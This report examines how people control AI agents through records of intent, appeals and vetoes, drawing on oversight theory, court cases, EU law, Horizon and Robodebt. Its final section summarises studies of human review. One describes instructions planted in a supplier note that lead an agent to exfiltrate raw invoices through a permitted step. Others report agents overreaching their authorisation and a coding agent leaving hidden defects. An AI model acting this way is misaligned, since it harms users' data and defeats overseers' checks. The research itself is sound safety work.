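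Buijsman and Veluwenkamp use two military cases to show the difference such information makes. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had about 25 minutes before they struck. After five minutes, he decided that the report was probably a false alarm, partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles and partly because he distrusted the system. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm.

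In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after mistaking it for an attacking military aircraft. The ship's system had first identified the airliner correctly as civilian. An operator then forgot to reset the system's range, and the system picked up a different aircraft at a nearby base. The crew had the airliner's timetable on board, but the area's four time zones confused the man checking it. Other instruments showed that the plane was climbing, whereas an attacker would have been descending, but this appeared on screens far from the one tracking the plane's path.

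A defeater, or reason to doubt the system's output, helps only if the operator knows it exists, understands what it means and has time to use it. Recruiters who use HireVue, software that scores recorded job interviews, could check a score by watching the interview, but Buijsman and Veluwenkamp report that they are under too much time pressure. Alfrink and colleagues argue that a reviewer must also be able to use information beyond what the system supplied, and must have the power to change its decision.

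Defeaters, facts that undercut the reason for a decision, work best before anybody acts, as in Petrov's case. The city's reviewer gets them mostly from the tenant, and only after the money has gone. An appeal form that asks for a payslip, a rent statement and any expected change in the household would collect the most useful ones.

### Remedy and correction

Alfrink and colleagues say that if the tenant wins, she should have a right to a new decision, a reversal or compensation. A refund of £140 is enough if she lost nothing else. If she paid her rent late and her landlord charged her £30, the city should pay that as well.

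The city also has to fix the cause, and the right fix depends on the ground for the challenge. If an income figure was wrong, the city must correct the payroll data and look for other tenants with the same error. If the agent ignored an open appeal, a programmer has to fix the check for open appeals. If the limit, as worded, defeated the reason for it, Doyle can change "start" to "start or continue" on her own authority, because this tightens the limit. The change would protect everyone who appeals after their first deduction, including those who never noticed the problem.

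A city that handles each appeal separately can easily miss such patterns. In *Envisioning Contestability Loops*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024) describe challenges as a way to keep improving a system, and cite earlier work on monitoring challenges for signs of systemic flaws. Their 2022 framework adds that organisations could publish individual appeals, so that people can compare their treatment and find others in the same position. In a debt scheme, the city would have to remove names and anything else that could identify a tenant.

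### A system designed for challenges

Alfrink and colleagues built that framework from 19 sources on contestable AI. It has five features that a system should have.

| Feature | What it does | In the invented city |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | Limit what the system can do by itself, for instance by having a second system from outside the organisation check its decisions | The coded limits, and a check by software that a tenants' charity runs |
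| Interactive control | Lets an operator correct or override a decision, or lets people add information to it | An official changes a deduction, or a tenant enters her new rent |
| Explanations | Tell people how the system reached a decision and why the organisation thinks it justified | A letter with the figures, limits and reasons |
| Human review and intervention requests | Let people dispute a decision before somebody who can change it | The tenant's appeal |
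| Tools for scrutiny | Let outsiders examine the whole system | The published record of intent, error rates and design documents |

It also has six practices for the people who develop and run the system. Before building it, they assess the harm it could do and decide what people may contest. While designing it, they take an "agonistic" approach, in which they expect those affected to keep disagreeing about data and values, and give them a procedure for doing so. They test the system before release, monitor it afterwards, and teach its operators and the people it affects how it works. Outside bodies oversee the whole process.

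Two of the features bring back human checks that the city wanted to do without. Interactive control lets an official override a decision, which is a veto if the official can do it before the decision takes effect. The city could avoid this by keeping only the other form of interactive control, in which tenants add information. Human review brings back a person who examines individual cases, but only after the decision and only when someone asks. If 5% of the 4,000 tenants appealed and each appeal took half an hour, reviewers would spend 100 hours a month on them, a quarter of the time that the city saved by giving up advance review. The city can't sensibly cut this review too, because tenants could then appeal only to the agent. Reviewers can also be biased, so Alfrink and colleagues recommend comparing their decisions with the automated ones.

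The framework is a proposal that its authors had not yet tested, and many of their sources had not been tested in trials either. They expect it to suit local government, but probably not autonomous weapons or cars that share control with a driver, where the stakes are extreme or there is too little time. They later used a visual guide based on it in five workshops, where 18 practitioners redesigned existing public systems to make them easier to challenge. The workshops produced ten designs on paper, which give some idea of what designers would build but don't show whether a tenant could use it.

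### What people need in order to challenge

In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, Yurrita Semperena (2025) studied decision subjects, the people about whom an automated system makes decisions. Her doctoral research used two scenarios: an algorithm that helps officials find illegal holiday rentals and one that assesses loan applications.

She began with interviews about the holiday rentals, asking what information and procedures people would need to contest a decision. The answers suggested that contesting is cooperative work. People make sense of a decision with others, look for social support and face a system in which many parties share responsibility. Their ability to object depends on front-line officials and on third parties who can help. The benefits tenant might therefore gain more from an hour with an adviser who has seen 50 such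 letters than from a longer explanation in her own letter.

She then ran a quantitative study with participants recruited online, varying whether people received an explanation, whether they could appeal and whether a human oversaw the decision. Explanations and appeals improved people's views of how fair the information and the procedure were, but she found no evidence that human oversight did. A third study, which combined interviews with a large survey, did find that human intervention made decisions seem fairer, so a city that has given up oversight may not be able to rely on the earlier finding. People's views also depended on who the human decision-maker was, what type of model the organisation used and where its data came from. Yurrita Semperena concludes that human intervention need not mean that a person makes the final decision.

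The second and third studies measured whether people thought a process was fair, not whether it corrected mistakes. A tenant may consider an appeal procedure fair even if it almost never changes a deduction. The city should therefore also track how many appeals succeed and how many other cases it corrects as a result.

### Control or information

So far, challenges have been a way to correct particular mistakes. Kuilman, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024) give challenges a larger role in *How to gain control and influence algorithms*, because they believe designers can never list in advance all the reasons a system should respond to.

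Their argument starts from the frame problem, which the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in the early decades of AI. A program that reasons about the world has to work out what each action changes. Checking everything takes far too long, but if the program skips something, it may miss a change that matters. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated this with a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out to save the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers build a second robot that works out the consequences before acting. The bomb goes off while this robot is still working through irrelevant ones, having just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls.

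The city's designers have a similar choice. If the agent uses only income and rent, it will miss the sister who is moving out. If it has to cover everything that might affect a household, it could ask every tenant 200 questions and still miss something. Consulting people beforehand helps, but designers may invite the wrong people, and circumstances change. Kuilman and colleagues mention a navigation app that directed drivers through California wildfires.

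They conclude that conflict has to reveal what the designers missed, and that the designers must then adapt the system. When somebody objects, the designer can change the context, the telos or the saliency. The context is the data the system works with, so the city could start asking about changes in the household. The telos is the system's goal, and the city could stop rewarding fast recovery. Saliency is what the system can notice, and it might be at fault if the agent had a letter about the sister but gave it no weight. They argue that a person has to choose what to change because an automated process would run into the frame problem again.

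The argument for why no record can be complete is persuasive, but challenges also miss things. They reveal a missing reason only after the omission has harmed somebody, and only if that person notices and objects. Tenants also have no motive to complain that the agent took too little. If the city revised its record only in response to appeals, the limits would probably become steadily more lenient, whether or not leniency was right. The city would have to use random audits to find the reasons for stricter limits.

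It is also unclear whose control the challenges increase. In *How to gain control and influence algorithms*, the affected person raises the conflict and the designer decides how to adapt. This helps the designer's system meet the tracking condition, which requires it to respond to the relevant human reasons. But the tenant influences the system only if the designer agrees with her. TU Delft's *Give people control over AI systems that impact their lives* reports two arguments from Alfrink for contestability that differ on this point. The first is that challenges help governments improve their systems, which would only require officials to read the challenges. The second is that a contestable system respects people's autonomy, which seems to require that a challenge can succeed even when officials don't want it to.

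If Doyle can ignore a well-founded appeal, the tenant has only given Doyle information. If an independent reviewer can order a refund, the tenant has some control over her own case, though she shares it with the reviewer. A rule that pauses deductions during an appeal gives her control over the timing without needing anyone's agreement. To extend that control to the agent's treatment of other tenants, the city could let the reviewer require the council to vote on an amendment within a month. The council could still reject it, but would have to do so in public and record its reasons.

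## Has control through records and challenges worked where it has been tried?

Legislatures were governing officials they couldn't watch long before cities had software agents. The US Congress leaves decisions about air pollution, doctors' fees and road safety to agencies whose daily work few members follow. Political scientists have argued since the 1980s about whether Congress still controls those agencies. Courts have long judged officials by the reasons they recorded. Governments have also relied on records and appeals to correct automated systems, with some disastrous results.

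### Police patrols and fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, contrasted two ways for a legislature to oversee an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators check a sample of the agency's work for violations on their own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups the means to examine the agency's decisions, complain and seek a remedy, and they step in when somebody complains. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that fire alarms are usually the better choice, because legislators on patrol spend time on harmless decisions and still miss many harmful ones. They therefore rejected the critics' view that the scarcity of patrols showed Congress was neglecting its duty.

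In the invented city, an auditor's check of 600 random cases is a patrol, and a tenant's appeal is an alarm. But an alarm restrains an agency only if somebody can act on it. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast point out in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* that an agency with its own preferences will hold back only if its overseers can undo its decision or punish it, and that the agency may not believe their threats.

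The people who complain also have an interest in the result. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, observed that they usually want something more extreme than either the legislature or the agency does, so legislators can't simply take their word. Bawn was commenting on a model in which a complaint is credible if making it took money or effort, if lying would be penalised, or if the person complaining is known to want what the legislature wants. Organised groups have an advantage because they understand the agency's work and have a reputation to lose. Unorganised people must work just to find out how a decision affects them.

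Tenants in debt are mostly unorganised. If the supplier complains that the limit on deductions is too strict, the council will probably get a well-prepared report from people it deals with every month. A tenant has no such standing, but she can send a payslip, which the reviewer can check without trusting her.

### Procedure as a means of control

In 1987 McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued that legislators can steer an agency without following its work if they choose its procedures well. Duties to give notice, hear objections, keep a record and state reasons make it harder for the agency to ignore the groups the law was meant to help. Their later article explains why legislators can't just wait for a bad decision and reverse it.

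A breach changes what the overseers can agree on. Suppose the city could change its limit on deductions only if three bodies all consented. The tenants' board wants a limit of 8%, the council 10% and the mayor 14%, and each prefers whatever is closest to its own figure. They settle on 10%. If the agent then starts taking 12%, the mayor prefers this to the agreed limit and blocks any correction. The 10% limit is no longer enforced, even though everyone knows about the breach and nobody has changed their mind.

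If the agent takes 15%, all three bodies want a lower limit. But the mayor prefers 14%, so the mayor will refuse anything below 13%, which would be further from that figure than 15% is. The three bodies can punish the agent's owner and still end up at 13%, three points above their original agreement.

McCubbins and colleagues conclude that procedures must operate before the agency acts. In the most formal kind of US rule-making, an agency announces a possible change, invites comments, holds a hearing where people can question witnesses, and produces a record with its evidence and its reasons for rejecting other findings. The process is slow partly to give people who would lose from the change time to alert their representatives, who can act while the old policy is still in force.

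Legislators in this theory don't watch the agency, but they get a chance to block it, which weakens the comparison with a system that nobody can stop. The benefits agent gave the tenant no such chance, because it sent her letter on the day it took her money. The city could come closer to the theory by announcing each change of model or limit in advance and delaying it so that people have time to object, even if it still didn't review individual deductions beforehand.

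Procedure also decides which side has the burden of proof, and that side tends to lose when nobody knows much about a product. McCubbins and colleagues give the example of drugs, which a manufacturer must prove safe before selling, and chemicals, which a regulator must prove dangerous before banning. The choice of who had to prove their case had terrible consequences in Britain and Australia.

In *The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act*, the three political scientists, writing together as McNollgast (1999), distinguish agency drift, in which officials pursue their own policy, from political drift, in which a powerful politician pushes the agency away from what the legislature agreed. A city has to worry about both, since the agent might stray from its limits, or a mayor short of money might press the benefits office to interpret those limits loosely.

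The 1946 Act set the basic procedures for US federal agencies. Many lawyers regard it as an uncontroversial tidying of existing practice, but McNollgast argue that Democrats accepted it only after Roosevelt's death had made them less sure of keeping the presidency and years of Democratic appointments had made the courts friendlier to them. Procedures that slow change would then protect policies they had already won. If this is right, a duty to consult and give reasons isn't neutral, and a council could use it to make its debt policy hard for the next council to change.

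The main empirical criticism came from a case where the theory should have worked. In *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, Balla (1998) examined how the agency that ran Medicare, the US health insurance scheme for older people, handled comments on a new system for paying doctors. The theory predicted that the agency would favour the doctors the reform was meant to benefit, but the agency responded more to doctors who expected their fees to fall. Balla studied one procedure in one reform, and he does not conclude that Congress had little influence over the agency. But the result suggests that a consultation may mostly increase the influence of those with the most to lose.

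There is better evidence that attention from overseers has some effect. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, studied more than 14,000 infractions by agencies and found that those that received a congressional hearing were 18.5% less likely to recur. Committees choose which infractions to hear, so the hearings may not have caused the whole difference. Even if they did, most of the infractions that would have recurred without a hearing still recurred after one.

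### Judging officials by their recorded reasons

US courts hold agencies to their reasons more strictly than they hold legislators or other judges. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, notes that the Supreme Court regularly upholds laws on grounds that Congress never stated, and that an appeals court may uphold a judgment that was right for the wrong reasons. But courts may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted.

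The rule comes from a dispute over the reorganisation of a utility holding company. Its managers had bought shares in the company while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering their reorganisation plans, and the Commission refused to let them profit from those shares. It relied on earlier court decisions about the duties of people who manage others' money. In *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp* (1943), the Supreme Court held that those decisions didn't support the order. The Commission might have been able to justify the order from its own expertise, but it had not made the necessary findings, and the Court would not make them for it.

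The Commission then reconsidered the case and, in the Supreme Court's words, "recast its rationale, and reached the same result". The Court upheld the new order in 1947, so the managers lost their profit even though they had won their challenge to the Commission's original reasons. The same could happen to a tenant if the city withdrew a badly justified deduction and then imposed it again with a better justification.

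When a court rejects an agency's reasons and the agency decides again, it can also choose a different policy. In 1981 the US road safety agency cancelled a rule that would have required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. Carmakers had planned to fit nearly all of them with automatic belts that owners could detach, and the agency said it could no longer be confident that the rule would make people safer. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court found this explanation inadequate. It said that if detachable belts were the problem, the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags. The Court also said an agency must examine the relevant data and connect the facts it finds with the choice it makes. In 1984 the government issued a new rule that phased in automatic protection.

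If the council dropped the 10% limit because a few tenants had found a way around it, a reviewer with Doyle's list of rejected options could ask why the council had not considered closing the loophole instead. The reviewer would not have to decide which limit was best.

A harder problem arises when officials give an adequate reason that isn't their real one. In 2018 the US Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, decided to ask everyone in the 2020 census whether they were citizens. He said the Department of Justice had requested the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But according to Justia's summary of the evidence in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), he had taken steps to reinstate the question a week after taking office, with no concern for enforcing the Act. His staff had tried to get other agencies to request citizenship data before turning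 to the voting-rights explanation.

The Supreme Court held that asking the census citizenship question broke neither the Constitution nor the Census Act, according to SCOTUSblog's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), but it voted five to four to send the decision back because the evidence didn't match the explanation. Steptoe's *Supreme Court Agrees with Judge Furman That Census Citizenship Question Was Added* quotes Chief Justice Roberts, who wrote that accepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of requiring reasons. Courthouse News reports that Justice Thomas, joined by two other justices, objected that the Court was overturning an otherwise adequate explanation only because it doubted the official's sincerity. He feared that opponents of any policy would now look for hidden motives.

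The challengers could not have exposed the pretext from the official memorandum alone. They also had internal emails and testimony, which courts rarely allow in such cases. A city's record of intent is like that memorandum. If the council recorded that its aim was to recover money fairly, but wrote to the supplier only about how to meet a revenue target, a reviewer who saw only the record would find nothing wrong.

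In all three US cases, the duty had force because the court could set the decision aside. The agency then had to go through the process again before its policy could take effect. McNollgast argue that this prospect restrains agencies in advance, because a decision that departs from the law may not be worth defending. Delay alone can be enough to defeat a policy. The government had to print the census forms within weeks of the judgment, so it gave up the question, whereas the Securities and Exchange Commission had time to try again.

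A city that refunds only the tenants who win their appeals faces a much weaker sanction. Suppose it wrongly takes £140 from each of 500 tenants and 25 of them appeal successfully. It repays £3,500 and keeps £66,500. If a reviewer could set aside every deduction based on the same bad reason, the city would have to repay all £70,000 and would have a motive to check the reasons before the agent acted on them.

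### Rights against automated decisions

In the United States, people can challenge many automated government decisions under the constitutional guarantee of due process, which requires the government to give them notice they can understand and a chance to object. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* describes obstacles, including opaque letters, claims of trade secrecy and the state's greater resources. It reports on a workshop where a woman with severe physical disabilities explained how difficult it was to challenge Idaho's Medicaid agency after the agency automated its assessment of people's needs.

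Idaho also had a successful challenge. When the state cut the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities, it at first refused to reveal the formula behind the cuts, calling it a trade secret. After a court ordered the state to disclose it, experts found serious faults in the data and the statistics. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the method was so unreliable that it violated due process, and the state later agreed to replace it. The case took years and needed lawyers from a civil liberties organisation, but it changed the system and not just one person's budget.

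One of the workshop's recommendations is that if the law promises medically necessary care, applicants must be able to present evidence of need that the software doesn't consider. Otherwise the software's inputs replace the legal test. Likewise, a reviewer in the city shouldn't refuse to hear about a tenant's heating bill just because the agent has no field for it.

EU law gives people more specific rights.

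| Provision | What a person can ask for | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision and its consequences | Other people's data and trade secrets may restrict what they receive |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Freedom from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects | Contracts, consent and specific laws can permit such decisions, with safeguards |
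| AI Act, Article 86 | A clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision | Covers most listed high-risk uses, and only where other EU law doesn't already give the right |

If a contract or consent permits an automated decision, Article 22 guarantees people at least the right to obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the result. If a law permits the decision, that law must itself include suitable safeguards. An EU city would most likely need such a law to run the benefits agent. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation but not to a different decision, so it is not enough by itself to let them contest the result.

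The EU Court of Justice explained what "meaningful information" requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit assessment had rated her finances as insufficient. The assessor, Dun & Bradstreet, refused to tell her how it had reached its rating, citing trade secrecy.

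The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company had applied to her data. Handing over a complex formula would not satisfy this duty, but showing her how far different personal data would have changed the result could. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed material to the regulator or court, which then weighs the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

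The words "actually applied" make the judgment useful for control through records. A general brochure about how the agent works would not meet this standard, nor would a justification that a newer model writes months later. The city would have to know which income figure and limit the agent used in February. However, Freiesleben and colleagues showed that an account of how different data would have changed the result seldom proves that the decision was wrong.

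Some of these rights are changing or have been delayed. The Digital Omnibus postponed duties for high-risk systems under the AI Act to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act from most of those duties, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so people may not be able to rely on it much before then. In November 2025 the European Commission separately proposed rewording Article 22 to make clearer when companies may use automated decisions for contracts. The United Kingdom has gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most automated decisions with significant effects that don't involve especially sensitive data, as long as people can get information, make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

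There is little evidence of how often people use these rights. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum, a research organisation, reviewed how European courts and regulators had applied the GDPR to automated decisions up to 2022. They drew on more than 70 judgments, regulators' decisions and guidelines, which is few for a law that had applied across the EU for four years. That count excludes complaints that companies settled themselves, and nobody knows how many people had a good case but never learned that software had made the decision. A city therefore shouldn't assume that people will use a right just because it exists.

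### Horizon

Around 2000, the British Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system built by a company that became part of Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches, entered their sales into it. When Horizon showed more money than there was in the till, the Post Office generally demanded that the subpostmaster make up the difference. It prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting.

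In the first volume of its report, published in July 2025, the public inquiry estimated that about 1,000 people had been convicted on evidence from Horizon, and found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. After 555 claimants sued the Post Office, the High Court found in 2019 that errors in Horizon could create shortfalls that didn't exist, and that the early version was not remotely robust. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

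English law made the prosecutions easier. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament abolished that requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, which thought it impractical. Courts then presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence that it hadn't. A subpostmaster could rarely produce such evidence, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held it. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption.

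Fujitsu stored detailed data about Horizon transactions and kept lists of the system's known faults. Its staff could also alter branch accounts remotely. The Post Office often didn't obtain the full data, and it failed to disclose important problems to the people it prosecuted. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it said that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a figure from an unreliable system as a real loss that the accused had to disprove.

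The system lacked auditability because only the accuser could read the log. Contestability was weak too. Subpostmasters could phone a helpline, but Horizon had no function for recording a disputed shortfall. Staff falsely told many of them that nobody else was having such problems, which kept them from seeing a pattern. By the time a court examined the system, people had raised the alarm hundreds of times, but they had raised it with the Post Office, which was seeking the money.

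### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a faulty calculation, and anyone who understood it could see the fault. The government took a person's annual income from the tax office, divided it by 26 and assumed that they had earned that amount every fortnight. But entitlement to benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job and receives benefits of A$500 a fortnight until June. She correctly reports that she earned nothing in those 13 fortnights. Her average income over the full year is A$1,000 a fortnight. If that income would have disqualified her from benefits, the scheme calculates that she was overpaid A$6,500 (13 × A$500), although she owes nothing.

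Before Robodebt, officials had investigated such discrepancies and often asked employers for details. The scheme made recipients provide these details themselves, and some had to find payslips from several years earlier. If they didn't respond or couldn't prove their earnings, the scheme used the average. The number of people asked to explain a discrepancy rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that early letters had left out the dedicated helpline's phone number.

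In 2021 a Federal Court judge approved a settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million of it. The government had already begun to refund the money. In 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

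The scheme lacked valid authority from the beginning. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that the law didn't permit debts based on averaging, but the proposal that went to the cabinet omitted this advice. A proper record of intent would have needed a signed entry naming the legal power for each debt. This might not have stopped officials determined to go ahead, but it would have made the legal problem much harder to leave out.

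Some people challenged their debts and won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard social security appeals, ruled that an average could not by itself prove a debt. The government accepted the result in that case and similar ones, and didn't appeal to the next level, where the tribunal published its decisions. It went on using averages against other people until November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court. Until then, successful challenges corrected individual debts but didn't change the system. Contestability also requires a way to turn one successful challenge into a correction for everybody else, and that was missing.

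### What carries over to AI agents

Horizon and Robodebt are good evidence about records and appeals, but they aren't clean tests of control without supervision, because both had human staff, lawyers and managers. Closer supervision might not have helped, since many officials believed the figures or had reasons not to question them. The lesson about the burden of proof applies directly to an AI agent. If a tenant disputes the city's record of her income, the city should have to support the payroll figure it relied on. Courts have less reason to presume that an agent worked correctly than that an accounting program did, because an agent can respond differently to the same facts.

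The rule from *Chenery* also suits an agent. A reviewer should judge February's deduction on the grounds recorded in February's log, and reject any explanation that the city or a newer model gives later.

The US system of requiring agencies to give reasons works less well for AI agents because it depends partly on the work it takes to produce a reason. An agency that wants to depart from the law has to gather evidence, answer objections and persuade its staff to sign the result. A language model can write 4,000 plausible justifications in an afternoon. The city could therefore have a reason in every file and be no more careful than before, so auditors should give more weight to the evidence behind a reason than to how well it is written.

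Officials also respond to the prospect of a hearing or a defeat in court, because their careers and reputations may suffer. A court can't threaten an agent this way, so the sanction has to fall on the council that adopted it and the supplier that maintains it, and they have to be able to change what it does. Blame is also harder to assign when several agents divide the work. For this, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes a "decision–action lineage", a chain of records from the source data to the effect of an action, with an entry each time one agent hands work to another.

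Investigators can rerun an AI agent's decision, which is an advantage over investigating an official. The challengers in the census case had to reconstruct Ross's motives from emails, and could not test what he would have decided without the Justice Department's request. The city's auditors can rerun a deduction with one fact removed, if the supplier has kept the old model.

That advantage matters because an agent's mistakes may be harder to connect to each other. Robodebt applied the same wrong formula to everyone. When people compared their letters, on the website #NotMyDebt and elsewhere, they could see they had the same problem, and a ruling against averaging in one case could be cited in all the others. An agent that weighs each household's circumstances might overcharge one tenant because of an old payslip and another because it misread a letter about her rent. Each would receive a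 different explanation, and neither would have much reason to think the other's appeal was relevant to her own.

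## When are records enough, and when is a veto needed?

A successful appeal returns a tenant's money, but an official with a veto could have kept the agent from taking it. Whether the city should pay for that official depends mainly on how often the official would notice an error and how much of the harm a refund can repair. Some writers object to this approach because they think a person should make certain decisions, even if the person makes more mistakes than the machine.

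### The case for a person who can say no

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can stop it, and can disregard, override or reverse its output in a particular case. The Act requires case-by-case confirmation only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. An EU city could therefore let its agent make deductions without an official approving each one, but it would still need somebody who can halt the agent.

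In his talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman goes further, proposing that developers build capable models to ask for a person's approval before any consequential action, such as a large payment or the dismissal of an employee. He expects AI to outperform people at nearly all jobs, which would give companies, and perhaps armies and governments, strong reasons to let it run them. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its costs and benefits, not just press "okay", so the model might have to teach them the background and then quiz them.

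Schulman calls his own idea deeply flawed. Approval slows work down, so organisations would want to get rid of it. He worries most that regulators would come under pressure to keep AI out of jobs it could do well, and compares this to the union that lobbied to keep conductors on New York's subway trains. If a quiz took 15 minutes for each of the city's 4,000 monthly cases, officials would spend 1,000 hours a month on quizzes, so the city could use this kind of approval for only a few cases.

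For decisions to kill, the argument rests on legitimacy rather than trade-offs. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) reports that Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, considers a lethal decision legitimate only if a trained and well-informed person is accountable for it and has enough time to deliberate. He also asks whether a machine ought to make such decisions at all. Neither a lower error rate nor a perfect log would resolve these concerns.

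### The case against relying on approval

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, agrees with much of this but thinks a person's presence guarantees very little. The Army's C-RAM system shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies each target, but has so little time that a former operator described the job as just pressing the button that authorises the weapon. DiNapoli also cites the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who list nine roles a person in a loop may have. One is to correct errors, and another is to be a "warm body" whose job somebody wanted to preserve. Either role would satisfy a rule that only requires a human in the loop.

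Focusing on the last person in the chain can also hide earlier faults. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy's first report blamed the crew, and the Navy charged the captain with homicide. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely.

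Supervision can erode the skill it depends on. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, extend Mitchell and colleagues' account of this loss. When operators who are out of practice respond badly to a failure, their organisation may conclude it needs more automation, which leaves them with even less practice. Tsamados and colleagues want people and AI to work on tasks together so that the person stays involved.

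Haryanto, and Baum and colleagues, both concentrate on what people tell a system beforehand, while Cobbe and colleagues concentrate on what others can review afterwards. The case against approval is that one person's click should not be the main safeguard. None of them argues for giving up every power to stop a system. Haryanto's mandates, for instance, can be revoked.

### Matching the control to the stakes

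DiNapoli answers that people can control a system when they design and test it, when they operate it, and when they oversee its results, and that less control at one stage requires more at another. He compares this to a father who can let his four-year-old run ahead on a path because he has taught her to stop at the end, but who takes her hand to cross the road.

DiNapoli compares four well-known definitions of meaningful human control over weapons, three of which require a power to intervene. He rejects this requirement as too narrow and points out that many states already use defensive weapons that fire faster than anybody could intervene. He considers control meaningful if a person can understand and shape the system's outcomes, which may mean correcting a swarm of drones after seeing what some of them did.

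But one of his examples counts against this. An autonomous drone follows a group of enemy fighters through a city and fires when the expected civilian deaths are low enough to be lawful. One block later, there would have been no civilians nearby. A person might have waited. But a drone whose commander oversees only its general performance wouldn't wait unless its instructions required it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) rejects the trade for decisions to use force. It doubts that control during development can make up for little or no control when a weapon selects and attacks its targets. A city could take the same view of a few decisions. It might let the agent collect debts but never let it ask a court to evict anyone, however good the agent's record was.

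### How often reviewers catch errors

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions that an agent proposed. In one scenario, a user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks harmless to anyone who sees only that step.

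Each volunteer made 12 decisions with one of four displays, and half of the requests were harmful.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original authorisation and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
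| The same facts, with their combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Reviewers caught 45% of harmful requests with the ordinary prompt and about 76% with the best display. The difference between the last two displays may be due to chance, and Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. But the reviewers did much better when they could see what the user had authorised and what the agent had already done. A record of intent and a log can therefore make a veto more effective, though reviewing takes about twice as long.

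Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared approving each action with setting rules beforehand. In a simulated day, an agent proposed 18 actions to each of 113 people without a software background. Seven of the 18 went beyond what the person had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

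The people who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions they faced, letting 148 of 245 go ahead, while those who approved each action separately blocked about 60%. Most of the rule writers' failures came from decisions they had postponed and then made badly, rather than from limits they had set in writing. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 133 of the 148 excessive actions went ahead because somebody approved them when asked. Margaret Doyle's record sets a fixed limit on deductions, so she has no chance to postpone that decision and make it badly later.

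Expertise helps reviewers catch defects, but experts still miss many. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed tasks with a coding agent that sometimes left a hidden defect. The code passed the available checks, although the instructions warned that these covered only basic functions. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. Self-rated beginners fixed about 17% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only a few of each. In 79% of the cases they missed, the programmers rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so a city can't tell whether its reviewers are working well by asking them.

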